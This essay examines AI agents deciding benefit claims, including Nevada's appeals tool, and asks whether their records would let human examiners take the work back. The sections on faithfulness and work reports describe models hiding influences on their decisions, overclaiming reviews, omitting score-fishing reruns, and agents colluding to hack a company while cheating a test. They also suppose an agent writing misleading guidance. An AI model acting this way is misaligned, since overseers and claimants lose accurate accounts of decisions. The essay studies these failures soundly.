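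The tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents in the case. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, it then retrieves relevant material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and drafts a decision that analyzes whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee checks the draft, including the sections of law it cites, and either signs or revises it. If the referee disagrees with the recommendation, the department investigates why.

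Accounts conflict on when Nevada began using AI for unemployment appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the tool as already in use in May 2025. An award application from the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), claims that the tool cut decision times by up to 75 percent. But The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. The later account is more credible because it explains the delay: the tool had been less accurate than the department wanted.

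In those tests the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some of the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, says both problems are fixed. The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, and the state wants a slightly higher rate. At 90 percent, referees would have to catch 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000 drafts.

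Catching the tool's errors therefore depends on the referee's check. Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that a referee would spend three to five minutes on it. By March 2026, a spokesperson was saying 10 to 30 minutes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the tool saves as much time as officials hope only if the review is "very cursory". Shah's colleague Elizabeth Carmona pointed out that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's, so if the tool invented a fact and the referee missed it, the court might be unable to correct the error.

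Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, objects in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that AI drafted the ruling. Driscoll also expects referees to defer to polished drafts, especially in a process designed for speed. But Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that the system could be worthwhile if referees have time to review cases thoroughly and the department watches closely for invented material.

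The longer review time partly answers Shah. Half an hour is enough for a serious check of a simple appeal, but not of a five-hour hearing with several witnesses. Nevada's best protection is that the referee heard the witnesses at the hearing, unlike someone who reviews only the file.

For the same reason, Nevada could probably take the work back quite easily now. Its experienced referees wrote these decisions themselves until recently, and referees still run the hearings. That could change as staff turn over. Stanfield expects referees to do less legal research and calls the tool "somewhat of a training tool", and the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation promotes it as a way to train new staff. A referee trained that way might never have written a decision from scratch, and switching off the tool would remove both their source of training and their help with drafting.

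The department's most instructive records would be of cases where its staff disagreed with the tool. The draft, the referee's changes and the result of the investigation would show a trainee where and why an experienced person departed from the AI. But a duty to give reasons applies to the decision the department issues, so the department could meet it without keeping these records.

### Whether a person has to do the reasoning

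Existing standards arguably suffice for AI decisions. Courts generally review the stated reasons and the file, not an official's private thoughts. Officials have always reused standard paragraphs and signed drafts that assistants wrote. If an AI's letter states the ground and the evidence, it meets the *Goldberg* standard as well as a person's letter would, and an AI can write its thousandth letter of the day as carefully as its first. Sales is not enthusiastic about full automation, but points out that a properly built system could make it easier to give reasons by leaving a good audit trail. Until Parliament legislates, Sales expects courts to apply established principles case by case.

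In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) replies that those standards assume a person did the reasoning. He accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters such as a fishing licence, if there is an appeal to a person. For most other decisions, he wants a human official to work through the arguments. His main authority is an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider people's representations about a site that Aboriginal women held sacred. The minister relied on a summary, and the judges held that this was not enough because he had to "apply his own mind" to the documents. On that view, a Nevada referee who merely signs the AI's reasons has not considered the case.

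Pasquale also argues that generative AI only predicts the next word, whereas a human clerk who drafts an opinion applies legal reasoning to the facts. This is the weaker part of the case, because a claimant who receives a correct decision and a true account of it has little to complain about, however the text was produced. The argument also has little support in US law. Pasquale acknowledges that American law emphasises explanation where Australian law emphasises consideration, and relies on a Supreme Court ruling that an agency must "articulate" a satisfactory explanation. But many people have always contributed to an agency's explanations.

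In 1980 a federal appeals court required two military boards to explain why they would not upgrade a discharge to honourable. According to ACUS, the court thought that having to give reasons makes an agency focus on the values its decision serves, and so reduces the influence of prejudice. That benefit depends on the same person making the decision and explaining it, so a referee who spends five minutes on a finished draft gets little of it.

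Writing reasons also trains the writer, and this effect matters more for a hand-back. An examiner who has explained 500 refusals has had to decide 500 times which report to believe, and will be quicker and more consistent on the next one. An office could meet every American duty described here without any of its employees gaining that experience.

### What a refusal letter teaches

The benefits office might send the warehouse worker this invented letter, a slightly fuller version of its refusal:

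> We have refused your application for disability benefits. To qualify, you must be unable to work because of a medical condition. We considered your application, a report from your family doctor and a report from a hospital specialist. The medical evidence does not show that you are unable to work. You may appeal within 60 days.

This would probably pass as a brief statement of grounds because it names the rule, the evidence and the conclusion. A new examiner could learn from it what the office decided, which documents to look for and when the right to appeal runs out.

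Suppose the worker appeals and sends in a new examination by the same family doctor, who again thinks that the worker cannot do any job. The examiner has to decide whether this changes anything. The new examination corrects the problem that led the agents to prefer the specialist, but the examiner can't tell that from the letter. The examiner might reasonably conclude that the office had already considered this doctor's opinion and rejected it.

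One more sentence would have prevented the mistake: "We gave less weight to your doctor's report because the examination was 14 months old." It would help the worker as much as the examiner. But the examiner still would not know whether a ten-month-old examination is also too old, or whether the office would still prefer a specialist if both examinations were recent.

Template text makes the problem worse. The sentence about the medical evidence would fit a claim with two conflicting reports, a claim with one vague report, and a claim whose reports never discussed work. An office could send it to 300 people in a day and be correct each time, but an examiner who read all 300 letters would learn almost nothing about how the office weighs evidence.

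To fix this, the office should explain how it ranks medical reports in an internal note attached to the decision, which the claimant could request but would not have to read. The letters should not become training material, because they go to people who may be ill or short of money and who need to know quickly what went wrong and what they can do about it. A long account of the ranking would bury that information.

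### Approvals without reasons

Lawmakers wrote most of these duties for people who lose, so a successful claim may leave no explanation at all.

| Duty | What it puts on file | Whether it covers approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Brief statement of grounds (US) | The general basis of a denial | Only if the office grants less than the claimant asked for |
| Due process (US) | Reasons and evidence for taking away or refusing an entitlement | No |
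| Formal adjudication (US) | Findings and reasons on every material issue | Yes |
| English common law | Varies with the type of decision | Seldom, because fairness rarely calls for reasons when the person wins |
| GDPR Article 15 | How the system used one person's data, if that person asks | Yes, but successful claimants have little reason to ask |
| AI Act Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if the person asks | Generally no, because the person must consider the decision harmful |

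If the agents approve 600 of their 1,000 claims a day, they produce 150,000 approvals in a working year. Each approved claimant gets a notice with an amount and a start date, but no reasons. Examiners who learned the job from these files would see explanations only for denials, so they could easily become stricter than the agents without intending to.

The gap also causes trouble years later, when disability offices review old awards to see whether the claimant has recovered. Suppose the agents approved a claimant with a back injury and mild depression, and the back has since healed. The office may be right to stop the payments if the award rested on the back injury alone, but if it rested on the combination, the examiner has to look much more closely at the depression. Without reasons for the approval, the examiner has to guess or judge the original claim again from the medical reports.

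Appeals leave a better record. A Nevada referee issues a written decision whichever side wins, so the department's files contain reasons for successful claims as well as failed ones. But only disputed claims reach a referee, so these decisions don't cover an office's most routine approvals, which a new examiner needs to recognise quickly.

Excusing officials from explaining approvals made sense when people had to write the explanations. Writing reasons for 600 approvals a day, at five minutes each, would take 50 hours of staff time. An AI agent could cheaply write a sentence or two on each, naming the evidence that decided the claim and any doubt it had to resolve. No American duty to give reasons requires this for routine approvals, so an agency that wants its staff to be able to take the work back would have to add the requirement to the agents' standing instructions and check that the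 sentences were true.

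## Are an AI's stated reasons the reasons it acted on?

The sentence of reasons an agent writes on each claim helps the examiners who replace it only if it is a faithful explanation, meaning that it matches what produced the decision. An explanation can be lawful, clear and accurate about the claimant's health without being faithful. Examiners who learn the job from unfaithful reasons will decide differently from the agents they replace, while believing that they are deciding the same way.

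### One refusal, run again

The agents' note on the warehouse worker gave one reason for preferring the hospital specialist: the family doctor's examination was 14 months old. Suppose the office still has the agents and runs the claim again on copies of the file, changing one fact at a time. The application also mentions two weeks spent helping in a cousin's shop, which appears in neither the note nor the letter. A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the office runs each version 30 times, with these invented results:

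| Version of the claim | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| As the worker filed it | 28 |
| With an examination one month old | 27 |
| Without the two weeks in the shop | 4 |

A recent examination makes almost no difference to the result, but leaving out the shop work reverses it, so the shop work decided the claim, not the stated reason.

If the worker reapplied with a new examination, an examiner who relied on the note would probably approve the claim, although the agents would have refused it again. The examiner might also refuse someone with an old examination and no recent work, whom the agents would have approved.

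The office may well prefer the examiner's results, since discounting old examinations is a defensible rule and two weeks in a shop is weak evidence that someone can keep a job. But the office would be changing its policy without knowing it. Claimants whom the agents had refused over a few days' work would stay refused, because nothing in their files would give anyone a reason to review the decision.

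Something similar happened when *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven real models on altered loan, job and university applications. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the applicant's debts were an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application but were outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it, and it cited religion neither time. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

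That effect is small, and most of the others Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring were about the same size. An examiner reading old files one at a time would not notice it. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found a comparable mismatch in simulated immigration decisions by older models, which stated that gender should not matter but slightly favoured women.

### Planting the cause

Researchers usually can't know in advance which fact will sway a model, so many of them add one to the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentions the hint.

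Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted cues, such as a pattern in where the right answers appeared, and the models followed cues that their reasoning never mentioned. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Models that had learned through further training to exploit hints for reward disclosed them less than 2 percent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing a hint they had used.

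Young ran a similar test with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Chen's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

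It is more worrying for a government office that the hint appeared far more often in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For one OpenAI model, it appeared in 93 percent of the reasoning and none of the answers. In the benefits office, the final answer is the refusal letter, so if the office kept the letters and deleted the agents' working material, it could be discarding the more candid account.

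The subtitle of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a fair objection to all hint tests, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and one that omits a minor influence may still describe the main ones correctly. A successor only needs an account of the model's workings that is good enough to predict what the office would do with the next claim.

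### Predicting the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation of one decision helps predict its decision in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles, of patients or employees for example, and asked each model for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other models then predicted what that model would decide if one or two facts in the profile were changed, both without and with the explanation. If the predictors get 70 out of 100 right without the explanation and 79 with it, the explanation has removed nine of their 30 errors, or 30 percent.

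Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the errors, depending on the model. This benefit counts against dismissing AI explanations, but most of the errors remained. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

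A trainee who studied the first of those explanations would have learned a clear rule that the model did not follow. Nobody has tested whether GPT-5.2's rate of 7.7 percent carries over to benefit claims. If it did, 77 of every 1,000 explanations would be misleading, with nothing to mark which ones.

The office could find some of these by testing, as long as it still has the agents. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated investigator that looks for odd behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on edited prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator replaced the labels "max" and "min" with "a" and "b", the model misread it in only one of 30. An investigation costs $1 to $2, so testing a thousand past claims would cost perhaps $2,000, or several times that if the files are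 long. That is far less than the cost of retraining 200 examiners on the wrong rules.

It is less clear whether an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is more informative than another model's. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its answers predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, and infer that models have some private knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such knowledge when they trained two small models to predict their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two studies used different models and methods, so both results may hold. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker models predict that behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident,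 specific and often wrong.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) found that the stated steps mattered more to the answer in the more capable of two models. But Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend among the leading companies' models, and Young found almost no link between a model's size and its disclosure rate.

### Accounts of work done

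The files also contain statements about what the agents did, such as "we considered all the medical evidence". These should be easier to get right than reasons, because an agent has a record of which documents it opened, but the results are still poor.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and report how they had done it. All the files fitted within the models' working memory, and reading one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent still did not open at least one file. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose that it hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents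 that had opened every file.

Records of real software projects show the same weakness. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the agents' activity and found a false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions from the same collection. The agents' closing reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which is reasonable for a summary. But the further an agent's work departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan. The reports are therefore least reliable in the unusual cases, where a new examiner would need them most.

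*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an evaluation for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether two models could invent a better way of training AI. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns at the time as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left its own out. Little in either write-up was directly untrue, but a reader without the transcripts would have believed that methods which did very little had worked.

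Agents that process claims may do better than agents that write software, since claims tasks are shorter and more alike. But the file reviews, which are the closest match to an examiner's work, produced some of the worst figures.

Another AI can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each report with the record of the work, and it scored 93 percent on a measure that balances false alarms and missed errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a similar task to an older, smaller model, which did badly. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader of the log had judged unsupported. Both checkers need the logs, so neither would help an office that had kept only the reports.

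### Officials rationalise too

A defender of AI decisions could reply that people also give reasons they did not act on. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran what amounts to a hint test on 32 US federal judges, who had 55 minutes to decide an appeal. Each judge read about one of two defendants, who differed in legally irrelevant ways. The rates at which the two groups upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent, yet the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. The sample was small, and the effect may not be general. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy.

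Courts, too, seldom question whether an official's stated reasons were the real ones. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the Commerce Secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce voting rights law. More than 12,000 pages of internal material showed that he had wanted the question from about his first week and that his staff had then looked for an agency to request it. His policy director saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to the department. But it stressed that the case was unusual and that a court may not reject an agency's stated reasons merely because officials might also have had unstated ones.

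The reply works as a point about fairness, since a legal system that tolerates rationalising officials can hardly condemn an AI system for the same habit. It works less well as a point about handing work back to people, because the human who wrote the reasons is usually still available. A new examiner can ask an experienced colleague why a claim failed, and that colleague normally helps to train newcomers. A trainee who sits beside the colleague for a month will see them pause over two weeks in a shop, even if their written reasons never mention it.

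Questioning people has limits, since someone who rationalised on paper may do it again in conversation. The agents are easier to examine in one respect, because the office can give them the same case 30 times with one fact changed and erase their memory each time. This is impossible with a judge, so Spamann and Klöhn had to give different versions to different judges. But the office loses that advantage when it switches the agents off, unless it has already run the tests. A hidden habit in one of 200 examiners would affect about five claims a day, while the same habit in a single model handling every claim would affect all 1,000.

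### When the agent writes its successors' file

None of these failures requires bad intent. Owen and Bye could not tell whether their models were cheating, confused or incoherent. An agent with unauthorised aims would be a more serious problem, because it would have a motive to make its file misleading in a particular direction.

If an agent that approved doubtful claims to clear its queue also wrote the office's guidance, the guidance might say that a short letter from a family doctor is normally enough evidence. New examiners would read that as settled practice and go on approving the same kind of claims after the agent had gone. Comparing the guidance with the agent's case notes and letters would not expose the problem, because the agent wrote those too. Confirmation from a second agent might add little, particularly if both ran on the same model. Agents can also act together. Smyth and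 colleagues cite a recent incident in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation coordinated to hack the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

Records that the agent did not compose are better evidence here. They include the doctor's original report, the mail room's date stamp, the bank's confirmation of a payment, and the log that the surrounding software makes of each action as it happens. Falsifying these is harder than writing a misleading note, provided the office stores them where the agent cannot change them. The agent's private reasoning is weaker evidence than these records but better than its notes. It revealed the reruns in Epoch AI's test, but an agent that expected its successors to read its reasoning could learn to leave such details out.

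Independent records mostly establish what happened. A log can prove that an agent opened the worker's application, but not that the line about the shop decided the claim. Changed-fact tests could normally show whether it did, but a model that recognised a test might behave differently during it. If the office distrusts the agents, its examiners may have to decide disputed claims again, starting with the application and the two medical reports and reading the comparison note only after they have reached their own view.

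## What should the files on an AI agent contain?

The European Union has detailed rules on the technical file and the automatic log, two kinds of record that an agent does not write itself. Together, these records would give new examiners a fairly good description of the system they were replacing, but very little help with the claims it had left open.

### The European technical file

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that decides who qualifies for essential public benefits is high-risk and needs a technical file. Article 11, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, requires that the file be prepared before the system goes on the market or into service, and kept up to date. The provider is responsible for this. It is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it.

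The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine parts of the file. The first two are a general description of the system, including its version and instructions for use, and an account of its design and development. The other seven cover the system's accuracy and limits, the choice of performance measures, risk management, changes over the system's life, the technical standards applied, the formal declaration that the system complies, and the plan for monitoring it in use.

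A new examiner would learn most from the pages on design. The provider has to explain the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. If the provider told the agents to discount old medical examinations, the file should include that instruction and the reason for it. But the file would include a tendency the model picked up in training, such as treating two weeks in a cousin's shop as proof that someone can work, only if testing had revealed it, because such a tendency is not a design choice.

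An office that buys its agents from a vendor might never see the file. *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep it for ten years and make it available to national authorities, who use it to check compliance. The article gives the office no access as a "deployer", so the office would have to negotiate for a copy in its contract. An office that commissions a system and runs it under its own name counts as the provider and holds the file itself.

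*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, comes closer to a handover duty. When one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A list of failure modes would greatly help examiners identify which old decisions to distrust. However, the provider owes this duty to a company that wants to keep running the AI. The act already let small and medium-sized firms supply the file's contents in simplified form, and the amendments extend this to somewhat larger companies, so an office that buys from such a vendor may find less in the file.

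### Logs and deadlines

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log has to capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. The article lists fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. For a benefits agent, the provider largely decides which events are relevant. A log of errors, version changes and shifts in the refusal rate might comply, even if it contained nothing about why the agents refused the warehouse worker.

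Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. At 1,000 claims per working day, six months covers about 125,000 claims. If the office reviews awards after three years, the log of the original decision could already have been deleted. The retention period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, so an office could reasonably keep each log until the next review, unless data protection law prevents it. An office that keeps only the minimum could have a ten-year-old account of how its agents were meant to work but no log of what they did more than six months ago.

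Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who would be obvious candidates to lead the new team. The deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A suspension could amount to a hand-back without notice, but the article does not require the office to have anyone ready to do the work.

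Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, have been delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards.

Systems already in service on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that started using its agents in November 2027 and did not significantly change their design could therefore run them for two years and nine months without a file. At 250,000 claims a year, the agents would make nearly 700,000 decisions in that time.

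### Standards for logging

Engineers are still working out what makes a good AI log. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the main international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as providing capabilities, requirements and a common information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. Under the European draft, companies also use risk management to choose which events to log, according to VDE, a German engineering association.

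Routine approvals will make up most of a new examiner's work, but they carry little risk, so a log that starts from risk may hold only a few lines on each. Starting from risk is still sensible for finding faults.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started with a different problem, how to know who did what. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on giving AI agents their own network identities. People could then use a log to trace each action to a particular agent and to the person who delegated authority to it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST (2026) also asked for comments on non-repudiation, meaning proof strong enough that nobody can later deny an action. Galluzzo (2026) reports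 in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

Good tracing would help a successor with procedures. If a log links every payment above a certain amount to one official's delegation, the examiners know whose signature they need, but they would not learn from the log why the agent made each payment.

### American rules for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), governs federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. AI used for decisions on critical federal benefits falls into this class unless the agency documents why it should not.

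Before using high-impact AI, an agency must complete an impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, a schedule for reassessment, and costs. An independent reviewer inside the agency comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.

The agency has to compare the expected benefit with its "existing agency processes", which could help a successor a good deal. An office that made this comparison thoroughly would describe how people decided claims before it used agents, how long each step took and where mistakes occurred. Years later, that might be the only surviving account of how people did the job. But a few cost figures would probably satisfy the requirement.

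None of the memorandum's minimum practices requires a log of individual decisions. Agencies must ensure "proper system and use documentation", but must make their monitoring traceable only where possible. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, so a benefits office with a long queue might well get a waiver.

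Agencies must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, and they must have a plan for stopping if it performs badly. These requirements are the nearest American equivalent to a rule on hand-backs. They would be much stronger if the plan had to name the people who would do the work in the meantime and the records they would use.

### Caputo's dossier

M-25-21 is a White House instruction to agencies and creates no rights for the public. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes bringing this kind of documentation into the courts. Caputo argues that agencies need expertise to govern complicated matters, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to follow. Administrative law has responded by demanding more records and procedures, which have become a burden. Changing one number in an air-quality standard recently took three years, 700,000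 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could make government easier to understand without making it simpler, provided the law changes in three ways.

The first is a Model and System Dossier for every AI system an agency uses in an administrative action. It would document the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and form part of the administrative record. A claimant's lawyers could then use it to challenge a decision, whereas the European file goes to a regulator.

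In the benefits office, the version history might be the most valuable part. If the office changed models in June, examiners who studied the whole year's refusals would be looking for one pattern in the work of two systems, and could easily conclude there was none. The evaluation could also be useful if it included test claims with agreed answers, because trainees could work through them too.

Caputo's second proposal, the material-model-change trigger, specifies when an update to a system amounts to amending the rule the system applies. The agency would then have to follow a legal process, as it would for other changes to a rule. A new model that treated any recent part-time work as proof that a claimant can hold a job might set off the trigger. M-25-21 has a milder version, which requires only an internal reassessment after an update that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation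 misleading.

A trigger like this would leave successors a dated history of policy changes that might otherwise go unrecorded, but the threshold is hard to set. If it were ten different outcomes in 1,000 claims, procedure could delay routine vendor updates, and an agency that had to replace its model within days, as the State Department did in 2026, might be unable to do so lawfully. If it were 100, the office's policy could change substantially through a series of small updates that each fell below the threshold.

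The third proposal is deference to audit. Courts would rely less on an agency's claim to expertise and instead check that the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of claims.

This makes good sense for courts, but it could work against a hand-back. An audit might show that the agents decide 97 percent of claims correctly, but that wouldn't help an examiner complete a half-finished claim. And if a good audit were enough to win in court, an agency would have less reason to pay for detailed records of each decision. Caputo does want outsiders to be able to understand the reasons and evidence behind a specific decision. But the dossier describes the system, so the office would need a separate record for each claim.

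### A record that someone could continue from

Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) argues that an audit trail can satisfy the person who approves an agent's work without letting anyone reconstruct the agent's choices. An agent that needs approval learns what its supervisor accepts, which is not quite the same as learning the task, and its explanations may then serve to get approval. Where agents supervise other agents, the error can grow at each level, because each agent passes on an assurance that the next has to take on trust. Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited by Lumbroso, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

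Lumbroso's example of a record that nobody could reconstruct involves human judges in Virginia. Some nonviolent offenders were recommended for alternatives to prison based on a risk score, and the judge saw the recommendation as a ticked box on a cover sheet. Judges complied with the sentencing guidelines whether they followed the recommendation or ignored it, so they did not have to justify either choice in the file. The state counted compliance every year, but those counts could not have revealed what Stevenson and Doleac (2024) later found: at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those they gave White defendants. The study does not establish that written reasons would have narrowed the gap.

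An AI agent's files should record five things about every consequential choice: the options available, the one chosen, the reason, how uncertain the choice was and why, and what would have changed it. The last is the most important because someone else can test it.

In the benefits office, a bare event log of the warehouse worker's claim might look like this (the entries are invented, and a full log would also list every search and file access):

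```
01:12:04  agent 1  opened claim
01:12:05  agent 1  read application
01:12:07  agent 1  read medical reports 1 and 2
01:12:09  agent 1  sent task to agent 2: compare reports
01:12:10  agent 1  sent task to agent 3: monthly income
01:12:16  agent 1  saved draft letter: approval
01:12:21  agent 3  returned result
01:12:31  agent 2  returned note
01:12:33  agent 1  deleted draft letter
01:12:40  agent 1  sent letter: refusal
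01:12:41  agent 1  closed claim
```

An auditor could confirm from this log that the agents opened both reports before deciding. The auditor might also notice that agent 1 dropped the approval two seconds after the note arrived, so something in the note probably mattered, but the log does not include the note's contents.

A record built on Lumbroso's five parts, with two additions, would be more useful:

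| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused on 4 March under version 12 of the work-capacity rule. Agent release 7. |
| Options | Approve; refuse; order a new examination and decide afterwards. |
| Reason | The family doctor thinks the claimant cannot work. The hospital specialist thinks a desk job is possible. Preferred the specialist because the family doctor's examination was 14 months old. |
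| Uncertainty | Moderate. The doctors disagree about how long the claimant can sit, and neither report describes a test of this. |
| What would change the decision | A new examination that finds the claimant unable to do desk work would lead to approval. If the specialist withdrew the report, order a new examination. |
| Not checked | Did not contact either doctor. Took income from the application without asking the employer. |
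| Where the claim stands | Letter sent 4 March. The claimant may appeal until 3 May. If new medical evidence arrives, decide the claim again. |

The line on what the agents did not check follows another of Lumbroso's conventions. The last line is for the successor. If the worker appeals with a new examination, an examiner who has never seen the claim can tell within a minute that the new evidence addresses the stated reason for refusal.

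The line on what would change the decision is easy to get wrong. Lumbroso gives the example of a software team choosing how an app should keep its users logged in. If the team writes that it would switch designs if a security review required instant log-outs, a reader can use that to predict its choice. But if the team writes only that a mistake would take a week to fix, the reader learns how much work a change would involve, not what would prompt it. In an audit of ten such entries from Lumbroso's own projects, all ten gave the work involved.

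An agent can also fill in every line convincingly and still give the wrong reason. Lumbroso therefore proposes a two-step test. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether a particular change in the facts would alter the decision. The office then runs the same version of the model on the original material, with and without that change, and compares the results with the prediction.

The warehouse worker's record would fail. A reader would predict that a recent examination would lead to approval, but the office's reruns showed that the two weeks in the shop had decided the claim, and the record does not mention them. The office can use a failed prediction to identify records to investigate while it still has the agents. The failure doesn't prove that the agent was hiding something, because the model may be erratic or the rerun may lack some context.

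The evidence is thin. Lumbroso's position paper is based largely on one person's software projects, and nobody has yet run the test on the cases it describes. An office could also fill in the seven lines by rote, adding to the paperwork that Caputo complains about. Still, an agent can write the record in seconds, and even an untested record gives an examiner the state of the claim and the options that were open.

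### Storage and reading time

Storage requirements are a poor reason to keep less information. The estimates below assume 250 working days a year, six bytes per word and a reading speed of 200 words a minute. The log has 200 events per claim, each of which takes 500 bytes to store and three seconds to read. The transcript contains all the text the agents read and wrote, at 20,000 words per claim. In the last column, 200 examiners divide the 40,000 open claims among themselves.

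| What the office keeps | Storage per year | Time to read one day's claims | Time for each examiner to read their open claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record, 200 words | 0.3 GB | 17 hours | 3 hours |
| Event log | 25 GB | 167 hours | 33 hours |
| Full transcript | 30 GB | 1,667 hours | 333 hours |

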